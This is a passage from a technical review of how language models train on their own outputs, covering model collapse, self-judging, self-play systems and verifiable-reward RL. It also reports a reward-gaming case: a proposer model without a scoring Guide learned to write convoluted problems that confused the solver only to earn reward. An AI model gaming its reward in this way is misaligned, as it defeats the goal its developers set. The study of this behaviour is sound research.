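This sum never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64, so the typical error stays below 1.3 cm. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) proved the corresponding bound for linear regression. In its experiments with small language models, the loss kept rising when generated text replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to that data. In the height example, however, the first model, which used only the real heights, had a typical error of 1 cm, lower than that of any later model. Keeping the original data stops the errors from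 growing without limit but does not make the generated data useful.

### Model size and collapse

Collecting more data may not help if a constant share of it is faulty. Suppose 1% of the heights in a dataset are model-generated and are 10 cm too high on average. The estimated average will be 0.1 cm too high however large the dataset becomes. With 10,000 heights, this bias is already as large as the typical sampling error, and collecting more of the same mixture soon brings little improvement.

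Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues describe this kind of plateau in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024). In the simplified networks they analysed, a larger model could make the effect worse. A model reaches the interpolation threshold when it has enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. Beyond that point, a larger model may soften the effect but does not eliminate it. Ordinary language models train on many more tokens than they have parameters, so they are probably well below the threshold, but models that train on very little text might be above it.

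Kang and colleagues object that this theory relies on highly simplified models and that its language experiment used a model with only 124 million parameters. In their own runs, mixtures with rewrites had a lower estimated floor than web text alone, contrary to the prediction that any model-written text eventually does harm. Textbook-style text fitted the prediction better, especially at small data budgets. The difference may arise partly because the theory treats the original data as the truth the model should learn. Unfiltered web pages poorly represent the text researchers use to test models, so a careful rewrite can be an improvement.

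The rewriting experiments, however, cover only one generation. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a 4-billion-parameter model through 15 rounds of training on mathematical questions and answers that it had generated. The model treated the most common of its several answers to each question as correct. Accuracy peaked in round four and later declined. In round three, the new questions and answers were already no harder to predict than those from round two, a sign that they contained little new information. The experiment used only one model size, so it cannot show whether a larger model would have improved for longer.

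### What a filter adds

Even an imperfect verifier can stop this decline by rejecting bad output. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 0.54/(0.54 + 0.12), or 82%, are correct. The next model can therefore learn from better answers than its predecessor usually gave. If the verifier accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rate, the share of correct answers would stay at 60%, no matter how many answers the model generated.

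In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues found that even imperfect verifiers could prevent collapse in a model learning to calculate matrix eigenvalues and in another learning to summarise news.

The verifier limits how much repeated filtering can improve a model. Suppose a quarter of the wrong answers in the example contain mistakes that the verifier cannot detect, so it accepts them as often as correct answers. It accepts only 10% of the other wrong answers, so it still accepts 30% of wrong answers overall. If each new model reproduces the mixture it trained on, the share of correct answers rises to 82% after one round and 85% after two, but never exceeds 86%. The undetectable mistakes grow from 10% of all answers to 14%. A larger model that generates more answers would face the same limit unless it also made fewer of these mistakes.

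Selection can also start when the model that writes the text is trained. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) trains writers to stay faithful to their source documents and rewards them for text that is useful to the particular model learning from it. This addresses a weakness of the rephrasing experiments, in which a larger writer was not rewarded for producing what the learner still needed.

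The evidence so far suggests that scale makes self-written text more useful mainly by allowing models to write more of it. A model can learn more from a fixed corpus when another model of the same size rewrites it, but using a writer larger than about 8 billion parameters adds little, and no experiment reviewed here clearly shows that rewriting becomes more valuable as the learner grows. The largest improvements came with outside information, such as a writer's knowledge of code or a 72-billion-parameter model's solutions. Over many generations of training, how the text is selected matters more than how much of it there is. A model can select text without outside help by checking its own output, but only to the extent that it recognises mistakes it would otherwise make.

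## Whether larger models judge their own answers better

A model can filter its own output by judging it. It answers each question many times, scores the answers and trains on the ones with the highest scores, without help from a person, a stronger model or an answer key. The hope is that judging an answer is easier than producing it, just as checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 is easier than finding the factors of 8,633.

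A larger model might judge its own answers well enough for a round of self-training to raise its accuracy at all, which would be a one-off gain. It might also keep improving for more rounds, which could make up for missing data over a longer period. The evidence for the one-off gain is much stronger.

### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured what a model's judgement is worth before any training takes place. They compare J, the model's average accuracy, with J′, its accuracy after the judge's scores have changed the weight of each answer. Usually an answer counts if its score reaches a threshold and otherwise drops out. The generation–verification gap is

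gap = J′ − J

Suppose a model answers a question ten times and gets six answers right. It then judges its own answers, accepting five of the correct ones and one of the wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 83% are correct, compared with 60% of all ten, so the gap is 23 points. A judge that accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate has a gap of zero. If it accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, the gap is negative, and training on its choices makes the model worse.

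This measure makes strong models look like poor judges. If nine of the ten answers were correct, even a perfect judge could add only 10 points. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement:

relative gap = (J′ − J)/(1 − J)

This fraction is 58% in the first example and 100% for the perfect judge. For a whole test, they average it over all questions.

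If training reproduces the filtered answers faithfully, accuracy rises by the size of the gap. Accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to judgement. In the team's runs, two models gained more than the gap in their first round of training because they learned to write their answers in the required format.

### How the gap changes with size

The team tested base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from three generations of Qwen, three of Llama and one of Yi. The main test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each model answered 1,320 questions 128 times each and judged every answer once. The models judged answers by giving a probability that the answer was correct, by writing a short justification followed by a verdict or a score from 1 to 10, or by comparing answers in a knockout tournament.

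The table shows the results for Qwen-1.5 when the filter kept answers with a score of at least 8.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

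The relative gap grows with model size, apart from a dip at 7 billion parameters. Song and colleagues conjecture that each tenfold increase in pre-training compute adds the same amount to the gap, although the amount differs between model families. From 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, the gap rose by about 12 points, or roughly 7 for each tenfold increase in size. But filtering raised the largest model's ordinary accuracy only from about 75% to 77%, hardly more than the gain for the 4-billion-parameter model.

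Another experiment, in which models of one size judged answers from models of another, helps to explain why the absolute gap barely grows. A larger judge produced a larger gap on the same set of answers. But when the judge stayed the same, the gap shrank as the answering model grew, because a larger model's mistakes were harder to detect. These effects work against each other when a single model does both jobs.

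The team's results show that whether very small models can improve themselves depends on the method, although the team concluded that they cannot. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 gained less than a point when it had to justify its verdicts, but up to 4.6 points when the filter kept the answers the model rated most likely to be correct. Requiring an answer to pass two kinds of check raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 by 7.7 points. Three checks together added only 3.7 points for the 72-billion-parameter version, although that model had far fewer mistakes to remove.

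The trend was also less reliable in models already trained to follow instructions, as commercial chatbots are. It disappeared in the Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5 models of this type. It held in the Llama-2 models, but the team had only three of them to compare. Some newer models have already been trained on their own filtered answers, so another round may improve them less.

Sudoku is the clearest example of self-judgement becoming usable at large scale. On 288 four-by-four puzzles, Qwen-2 models of up to 7 billion parameters gained almost nothing from filtering their answers by their own judgement. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of its attempts, and filtering raised this to 25.8%. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters went from 1.7% to 7.2%, but Llama 2 and Llama 3 models of the same size got slightly worse. Checking a completed grid takes only a few simple rules, so it is surprising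 that most models failed. The team suspects that the models' training text contained plenty of checked mathematics but few checked Sudoku grids, so only models with stronger general reasoning could check the grids.

### Judging facts

Self-judgement barely helped on trivia. On 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, Qwen-2's accuracy rose from 6.5% at 0.5 billion parameters to 41.5% at 72 billion, but the gap stayed below one point at every size. Song and colleagues argue that a model needs the same knowledge to check a fact as to state it, so checking its own answers adds little.

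Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that models learning a new fact can recognise the right answer before they can produce it. They trained eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on paraphrases of 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. More training usually closed the gap between recognising and producing the answer, and did so faster in the larger models. Training on unrelated facts then reopened the gap, because the models lost the ability to produce an answer sooner than the ability to recognise it.

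The team saw a similar pattern in two much newer and larger models, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3, when it asked them about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct score half the time. When the researchers suggested a score, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If it judged its own answers equally well, filtering out the answers it rejected would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%.

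That is probably too optimistic. A model is likely to judge its own wrong score more plausible than one from a researcher. The trivia test used the models' own answers, so its near-zero gaps do not contradict these results. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether a model could improve by training on the facts it recognised.

For facts, the gap between recognising a correct answer and producing it tends to close rather than widen as models get larger, because a larger model needs less exposure to a fact before it can produce the answer. Smaller versions of the commercial models had wider gaps, and letting models reason for longer did not close them. Self-judgement might therefore help a model recover facts it has partly learned. Where public information was too sparse, the models could neither produce the answer nor recognise it, so a filter would have had no correct answers to select.

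The researchers also trained models on updated answers to old questions. The models began to give the updated answers but still accepted the old ones as correct, so a filter based on their judgements would let outdated answers through.

### How self-training can help without new information

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, offer an explanation of self-improvement that is consistent with the data processing inequality. A model may contain knowledge that does not appear in the answers it usually generates. Because it generates one token at a time, it can miss the complete response to which it assigns the highest probability.

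Suppose a response has two words, and the model gives "perhaps" a 60% chance of coming first and "yes" 40%. After "perhaps", three endings are equally likely, so each complete response has a probability of 20%. After "yes", one ending has a 90% chance, so that response has a probability of 36%. A model that always chooses the most likely next word starts with "perhaps" and misses the most probable response. Calculating the probability of a finished response is easy, but finding the most probable one can require searching through a huge number of responses. Self-training does part of this search in advance and stores the result in the model's parameters. As in self-play, the compute makes explicit what the learner's information already implied.

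Huang's team calls this process sharpening. It shifts probability towards the responses with the highest self-reward, a score that comes entirely from the base model. The simplest such score for a response y to a question x is

r(y|x) = log π(y|x)

where π is the probability under the base model. One method samples several responses, keeps the one with the highest score and trains on it. Another uses reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored outputs more likely. Its ideal result is proportional to

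π(y|x) · e^(r(y|x)/β) = π(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

A smaller β allows the model to move further from its starting point. With β = 1, training squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one. If the correct answer starts at 40% and four wrong answers at 15% each, the correct one rises to 64%. With β = 0.5, it rises to 83%. But if a wrong answer had started at 40% instead, the same training would have made the model more confident in it.

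In tests with seven models and six tasks, choosing the highest-scoring of 50 responses often beat choosing the most likely token at each step. The models that were then trained kept much of this benefit.

The sampling method depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the base model gives to good responses. If a good response comes up once in 100 attempts, 50 samples have about a 40% chance of including it. If it comes up once in 10,000 attempts, the chance falls to about 0.5%. A larger base model can help by producing good responses more often. Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can overcome poor coverage if it deliberately explores unusual responses. But exploration cannot correct a mistaken preference, because the score still reflects the base model's probabilities.

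### Self-judgement compared with true answers

Most of the results in *Mind the Gap* measure how well a filter would work. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on their own verdicts with models trained on true answers. It uses puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out who is who. The puzzles get harder as the number of people grows, and each has exactly one solution.

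Google's Gemma 3 models wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged every answer 16 times. Answers that passed at least a set share of these judgements became good examples, and those that failed at least that share became bad examples. The team discarded the rest and trained the models to prefer the good examples. The training puzzles had two or three people, while the test puzzles had two to eight.

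In a more elaborate version, the judge also wrote feedback, and the model revised its answer up to four times. The table shows accuracy on all test puzzles. For the simple version, it shows the result with the best of four thresholds.

| Parameters | Before training | Self-judging | Self-judging with revision | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
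| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The smallest model improved only with the strictest threshold and got worse with the other three. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by about 31% relative to its starting accuracy. The 12-billion-parameter model gained less, but came close to the accuracy of a 27-billion-parameter model that had not had this training.

The larger model also gained less from true answers, so it is fairer to compare the share of that gain that self-judging achieved. Simple self-judging achieved 13% of the gain at 1 billion parameters, 62% at 4 billion and 59% at 12 billion. Judgement therefore became useful somewhere between 1 and 4 billion parameters and was no better at 12 billion. With revision, the share kept rising with size, from zero to 72% and then 87%. The smallest model's revisions spoiled correct answers about as often as they fixed wrong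 ones.

Qi's team also tested the judges directly on 50 correct and 50 wrong answers. The 1-billion-parameter model accepted 16 of the correct answers and 15 of the wrong ones, which is practically guessing. The 4-billion-parameter model accepted 26 of the correct answers and 21 of the wrong ones. Evidently, even a weak preference for correct answers can be enough when training averages over many examples. In a separate test on 60 puzzles, the 4-billion-parameter model judged 53% to 60% of the answers correctly and the 27-billion-parameter model 68% to 90%, depending on the wording of the instructions.

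Factors other than size also matter, however. Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters improved from 17.3% to 19.4% by judging its own answers, compared with 30.6% when it used true answers. It captured only about 16% of the possible gain, far less than the smaller Gemma model, so results from three sizes of Gemma are weak evidence for a general rule about size.

The benefit was also smaller outside the puzzles. Training the 4-billion-parameter Gemma on its own verdicts on 20,000 examples of varied reasoning problems raised its score on competition mathematics problems from 75.8% to 77.4%, but did not improve its score on GSM8K. Doubling the examples to 40,000 added little and lowered the scores on two of the tests. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model could not reliably tell sound arguments from plausible but flawed ones, although they could not rule out other causes.

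### Whether the improvement continues

Song and colleagues repeated the loop with Qwen-1.5 models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, each time using the newly trained model to both write and judge the answers. The gap almost disappeared within two or three rounds on GSM8K, and within about four on the harder MATH problems. The larger models started out more accurate but did not keep improving for longer.

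As with any imperfect verifier, repeated filtering keeps the mistakes that the judge cannot detect. In the example with ten answers, the model gives five correct answers for every wrong one after the first round. If its verdicts stay the same, it now accepts every answer, so the gap is zero and accuracy stays at 83%. Real judges are less consistent and change during training, so reaching this point takes a few rounds.

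The results for repeated attempts fit this explanation. Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Self-training raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass@k for small k but lowered it for large k, so the model had lost some of its rare correct answers. The drop at large k occurred even when the 72-billion-parameter model acted as judge, but not when the team filtered with true answers. A better judge still accepts some wrong answers, and training concentrates on them.

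Qi's team ran three rounds with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma. Its accuracy on the puzzles rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, then 43.3%, then 44.1%. The last gain is within the noise, and at the other three thresholds the third round lowered accuracy. The share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts barely rose, from 78.0% to 78.8%. As the sharpening theory predicts, the model became more likely to give solutions it could already find, but found few new ones.

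These experiments do not show what a much stronger model would do. The Qwen-1.5 models date from 2024, and Qi's repeated rounds used a single small model from 2025. The study of facts included GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 but did not train them on their own verdicts.

The small Gemma model, at least, could still improve after one round of self-judging. When Qi's team used true answers in the second round, on the same easy puzzles, accuracy reached 53.2%, compared with 43.3% after a second round of self-judging. On puzzles with six to eight people, the figures were 30.2% and 20.3%. Switching to new, harder puzzles with four or five people in the second round made much less difference. Accuracy was then 44.8% with self-judging and 53.3% with true answers.

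## Language models that set their own problems

In the experiments on self-judgement, the models judged their own answers to problems that came from elsewhere. A model can also write the problems itself, which gives it something like the well-matched opponent a chess program has when it plays itself.

A system that sets its own problems has a proposer that writes them, a solver that attempts them, and a verifier that decides which attempts are correct. One model can play several of these roles, or copies of it can divide the roles between them. In each round, the solver attempts every new problem several times, and reinforcement learning makes the successful solutions more likely. The proposer also learns, from a reward that depends on how well the solver did.

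### Rewarding middling difficulty

A problem that the solver always or never gets right gives it nothing to learn from, so the proposer should earn nothing for it. Two systems from 2025 turned this idea into formulas. If p is the share of attempts that count as correct, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, reward the proposer with

1 − p, or 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails

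while Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use

1 − 2|p − ½|

and subtract a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch.

| Attempts counted as correct, out of ten | Absolute Zero reward | R-Zero reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero favours problems with even odds, and Absolute Zero favours the hardest problems that the solver can still occasionally solve.

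The systems differ more in their verifiers. In Absolute Zero, the proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and running the program gives the output. The solver then has to predict the program's output, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. Python checks the answer, so verification is reliable and takes little compute. The system started with only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

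R-Zero sets mathematics questions in ordinary language and has no such check. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. The system keeps a question for training if three to seven of the ten answers agree. Here p measures agreement, not correctness. An ambiguous question that splits the answers evenly earns the full reward, and the solver can learn to give a wrong answer that came up only three times in ten.

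### Gains by model size

The next table shows average scores before and after training. Absolute Zero's average combines coding and mathematics tests, while R-Zero's covers only mathematics, so their scores are not directly comparable.

| System and base model | Parameters | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder | 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
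| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder | 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Absolute Zero, Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3 | 4 billion | 42.6 | 49.9 | 7.4 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3 | 8 billion | 48.6 | 53.7 | 5.1 |
| R-Zero, OctoThinker | 3 billion | 26.6 | 29.3 | 2.7 |
| R-Zero, OctoThinker | 8 billion | 36.4 | 38.5 | 2.1 |

Larger Qwen models gained more from Absolute Zero. On coding tasks like those in training, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models kept improving after 200 training steps, by which point the smallest had levelled off. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-written problems.

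However, nearly all of the extra gain came from mathematics, where the three Qwen models improved by 7.7, 15.2 and 22.8 points. Their coding scores rose by 3.7, 5.0 and 3.6 points. These base models specialised in code, and the largest started with a lower mathematics score than the middle one, so some of its gain may reflect existing ability that the first test did not reveal. The Llama model gained less than a Qwen model under half its size, so earlier training matters at least as much as the number of parameters.

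R-Zero shows the opposite trend. In both model families the larger model gained less, even relative to its room for improvement. In the Qwen3 family, the smaller model gained 7.4 points and the larger one 5.1. (The text of the paper gives these gains as 6.5 and 5.5 points.) Much of the larger Qwen3 model's gain did not require a trained proposer. Questions from an untrained one raised its score by 3.5 points, compared with 2.4 for the smaller model.

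### Why the gains stop

Huang and colleagues also ran R-Zero for four rounds on Qwen3 models of three sizes. The table gives their average mathematics scores.

| Parameters | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

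The team concludes that larger models resist the decline for longer but do not escape it. The delay helped little, because the second and third rounds together raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by just one point, and the fourth lowered it by more than two.

In their 15-round experiment, Wang and colleagues used R-Zero with the same 4-billion-parameter model. Accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round four and fell to 28.9% by the last round. Over the same rounds, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4, so the model was losing solutions it had once been able to find. Five other self-training methods went through the same rise, plateau and decline.

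*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method that trains models on their own answers. The method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 37.1 to 40.3 in three rounds, and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds helped little or made the models worse. The larger model gained more, but both stopped improving at about the same point.

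One cause is the proposer. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, tracked the questions that R-Zero's proposer wrote. Over the first 50 training steps, a measure of how varied their wording was fell from 35 to below 20. It later recovered, but only because the questions had become extremely long, and longer texts contain more distinct pairs of words. When the team tested a fixed model with 8 billion parameters on questions from different stages of training, it tended to get more of the later ones wrong. The team attributes this to the questions' length rather than to a need for deeper reasoning.

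### A third role that judges the problems

Bailey and colleagues designed Self-Guided Self-Play to prevent this collapse. They tested it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. The goal was to prove as many of a fixed set of 3,323 problems as possible, however long that took.

The solver and the proposer both started as copies of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which DeepSeek had already trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs. In every round, the solver attempted each of the 3,323 problems eight times. For each problem the solver had never solved, the proposer wrote a simpler, related problem, which the solver also attempted eight times.

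A third copy, the Guide, scored the invented problems. It rated each one's relevance to the unsolved target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4. It also recorded whether the problem contained unnecessary assumptions, as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The Guide score is

G = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − unnecessary assumptions)

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 makes it zero. If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

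(1 − s) · G

The reward is also zero if no attempt succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in its batch.

Suppose an invented problem has a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no unnecessary assumptions, so that G is 6. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. For an equally relevant problem with a very convoluted conclusion, the reward is zero regardless of how often the solver succeeds.

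When the team removed the Guide, the proposer learned to write such convoluted problems. Over 80% of its problems ended up with conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", compared with less than 10% of the target problems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Such a statement is true if any one of its parts is true, so it can be simple in substance and still confuse the solver often enough to earn the proposer a reward. The solver had more solvable problems to train on in each round than it did with the Guide, but it proved fewer of the target problems.

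One target concerned the side lengths of a triangle. After 195 rounds with the Guide, the proposer wrote a related problem that assumed an order for the lengths, a case that a proof of the target has to deal with. Without the Guide, it wrote a convoluted string of alternatives for the same target.

### What the guided system gained

To estimate where progress would end, Bailey and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems solved so far:

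R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the number of outputs the models have generated, which stands in for compute. R₀ is the share solved at the start, A is the asymptote, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. C_mid is the value of C at which the system has made half of its total gain.

Self-play's fitted asymptote was 67.1%, which the team describes as 7% higher than the asymptote of the best ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. This probably means about seven percentage points, since the ordinary run had solved 59.5% after 4 million generations. Self-play passed the ordinary method's asymptote in fewer than 80 rounds.

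The Guide accounts for only a small part of this advantage. Without it, the asymptote was 65.5%, 1.6 points lower. The estimate is too imprecise for a difference this small to be strong evidence. Fits to random halves of the data varied by 1.1%, and leaving out the last 30% of the run lowered the asymptote by 1.6%. Still, the version with the Guide was ahead throughout training.

Tying each invented problem to an unsolved target seems to have mattered more. A proposer without the targets or the Guide wrote plenty of difficult problems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Training the proposer also helped. When the team kept the proposer fixed, the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the proposer could write and ran short of new ones, though it still did better than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

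The solver's training method could also stop the loop. Under CISPO, a widely used type of reinforcement learning, the solver soon wrote nearly the same proof every time. It then either always or never solved a given problem, so the proposer could get almost no reward, and self-play reached the same asymptote as CISPO alone. The main experiment avoided this with a simpler method, which trains only on correct proofs of problems the solver gets right at most half the time.

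After 6.3 million generations, or about 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the problems than the 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover. But the large model had only four attempts at each problem, while the small one had made about 1,600 and needed only one to succeed. The small model had also been training on these problems, so the result does not show that it would beat the large model on new ones.

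A second comparison is also weaker evidence for self-play than it looks. Self-play eventually solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. But the ordinary method scores zero on these problems by definition, and it had 4 million generations compared with 8 million for self-play. A second run of the ordinary method would probably have solved a few of these problems too.

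All three roles used a 7-billion-parameter model throughout. The team expects a larger proposer to write better problems, but did not test this.

### Should the model grow as it learns?

In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that the model should get larger as self-play proceeds. In their view, self-play continues to work only if each round offers more learnable information than the last, and a model of fixed size eventually stops improving because it cannot absorb the additional information. They measure learnable information by epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data, and add a limit on the learner's parameters.

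They suggest that developers could add parameters between rounds, use more of the existing parameters for each answer, or let the model reason for longer. A small proposer and verifier could also train a larger solver, and copies of the improved solver could then take over all three roles.

The mathematical part of the argument uses the total description length of the data, which is the length of the best model plus the information that still looks random to it. If a larger model can represent everything a smaller one can, its best total is never longer than the smaller one's. But the first part of the total, the structure the model learns, does not necessarily grow, because a larger model could reach a shorter total with less structure.

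In an experiment by the same team, more capacity did not always help. Proposers wrote coding tasks of the three types from Absolute Zero, and solvers of different sizes learned from them. As the solvers got larger, the measured information rose and then fell. Liu and colleagues think the largest solvers memorised the tasks instead of learning their structure.

Tasks proposed by the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 contained more learnable information than those proposed by the 7-billion-parameter version. But tasks from the newer Qwen3, with only 4 billion parameters, contained more than either. In a second experiment, the amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply over repeated rounds of self-play instead of rising. Neither experiment enlarged a model between rounds, so the main proposal remains untested. The researchers consider greater capacity necessary but insufficient, and also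 want the system to seek new material from outside. They caution that epiplexity, the measure of learnable information, is still new.

Wang and colleagues use the related term "learnable information gain" for something simpler. They train a small language model, with 160 million parameters, on the questions and answers from one round and test how well it predicts those from the next:

gain = average loss on the new round − average loss on the previous round

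A gain near zero means the new material is no harder to predict than the old. Unlike epiplexity, this measure does not separate structure from noise, since random text is also hard to predict. It was still a useful warning, because in all six methods it fell below a set threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping when it stayed low for two rounds raised the methods' average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, less than a percentage point below the average with the best possible stopping times.

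Stopping early avoids the decline but does not make the model improve for longer. To prolong the improvement, the team added outside examples that resembled the model's mistakes. This raised the average mathematics score of the team's method, which also gives more weight to unfamiliar material, from 53.6 to 55.7.

### How much human material remains

Yu and colleagues built R-Few to stabilise R-Zero. From the start, it uses about 2,300 or 11,600 human examples, which are 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The proposer sees up to five of these examples before it writes a question, and the solver trains on a mixture of human and invented questions of medium difficulty. With this human material, the invented questions stayed varied and did not grow longer.

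The table shows average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The last column gives the scores of General-Reasoner, a model trained on the whole collection.

| Parameters | Before training | R-Zero | R-Few, 1% | R-Few, 5% | Whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 41.9 | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 | 54.3 |
| 8 billion | 49.9 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 56.7 | 56.0 |

With 5% of the examples, the smaller model achieved 71% of the gain from the whole collection, and the larger model slightly exceeded the gain from the whole collection. This is some evidence that a larger model needs fewer human examples, although it comes from only two model sizes. The larger model gained less, 6.8 points compared with 8.8 for the smaller one.

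Human examples also widen the range of problems that a model invents. In the study of data scarcity, Yu and colleagues (not the team behind R-Few) had models write 1,000 tasks and estimated how many distinct kinds these contained. Without examples, the estimate was 12.0 for DeepSeek-V4 and 11.1 for GPT-5.5, both much newer than the models in the self-play experiments. The estimate was 20.0 for a set of just 175 human-written tasks, and 29.1 for the tasks of a proposer that could draw on that whole set. The newer models' greater general ability evidently did not give them a broad range of ideas by itself.

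Verifying answers is another obstacle outside mathematics and programming. The same team tested nine models as judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone could make the worse answer look better. The models' average rates of choosing the better answer ranged from 36% to 54%, about what guessing would achieve. Giving them a written list of criteria raised the range to between 64% and 84%. With such a list, a model with 20 billion parameters scored 83% and a related one with 120 billion scored 84%, so size made almost no difference between them.

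Self-Guided Self-Play depended on similar help. Its 3,323 targets came from a collection of school, competition and undergraduate problems translated into Lean by software. Two other provers removed problems that were too easy or demonstrably false, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini removed those it classified as unprovable. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrote 2,048 sample reviews to teach the Guide the right format, because the original prover had used that format only 55% of the time. The researchers developed the scoring criteria themselves by reading invented problems during a long trial run and penalising the faults they found.

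Absolute Zero came closest to avoiding such material, since it needed only Python and one trivial program. But its base models had already learned from huge amounts of human text and code. The large differences between Qwen and Llama suggest that this earlier training determined much of what self-play could achieve.

Adding compute to an unchanged loop usually improved results for a few rounds, after which they levelled off or declined. In the Lean experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning levelled off after solving roughly 60% of the problems, and changing the method raised the estimated limit by about seven points. Most of that gain depended on the unsolved human-written problems, which gave the proposer a target that the solver's success rate alone could not provide.

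## Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

Self-play often stalled because the model invented poor problems. Developers can avoid this by collecting existing problems whose answers a program can check, and training the model on its own attempts at them. This method, reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, produced reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer. The method requires correct answers or software tests, but nobody has to write out the solutions.

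### From verdicts to a training signal

In each training step, the model writes several solutions to each problem. A program gives a solution a reward r of 1 if its final answer is correct or its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, then compares each solution with the others for the same problem:

advantage = (r − mean reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards)

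Training raises the probability of tokens in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in solutions with a negative advantage. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The model can attempt the same problems again after each update, so a developer with more compute gets more labelled training text from the same problems.

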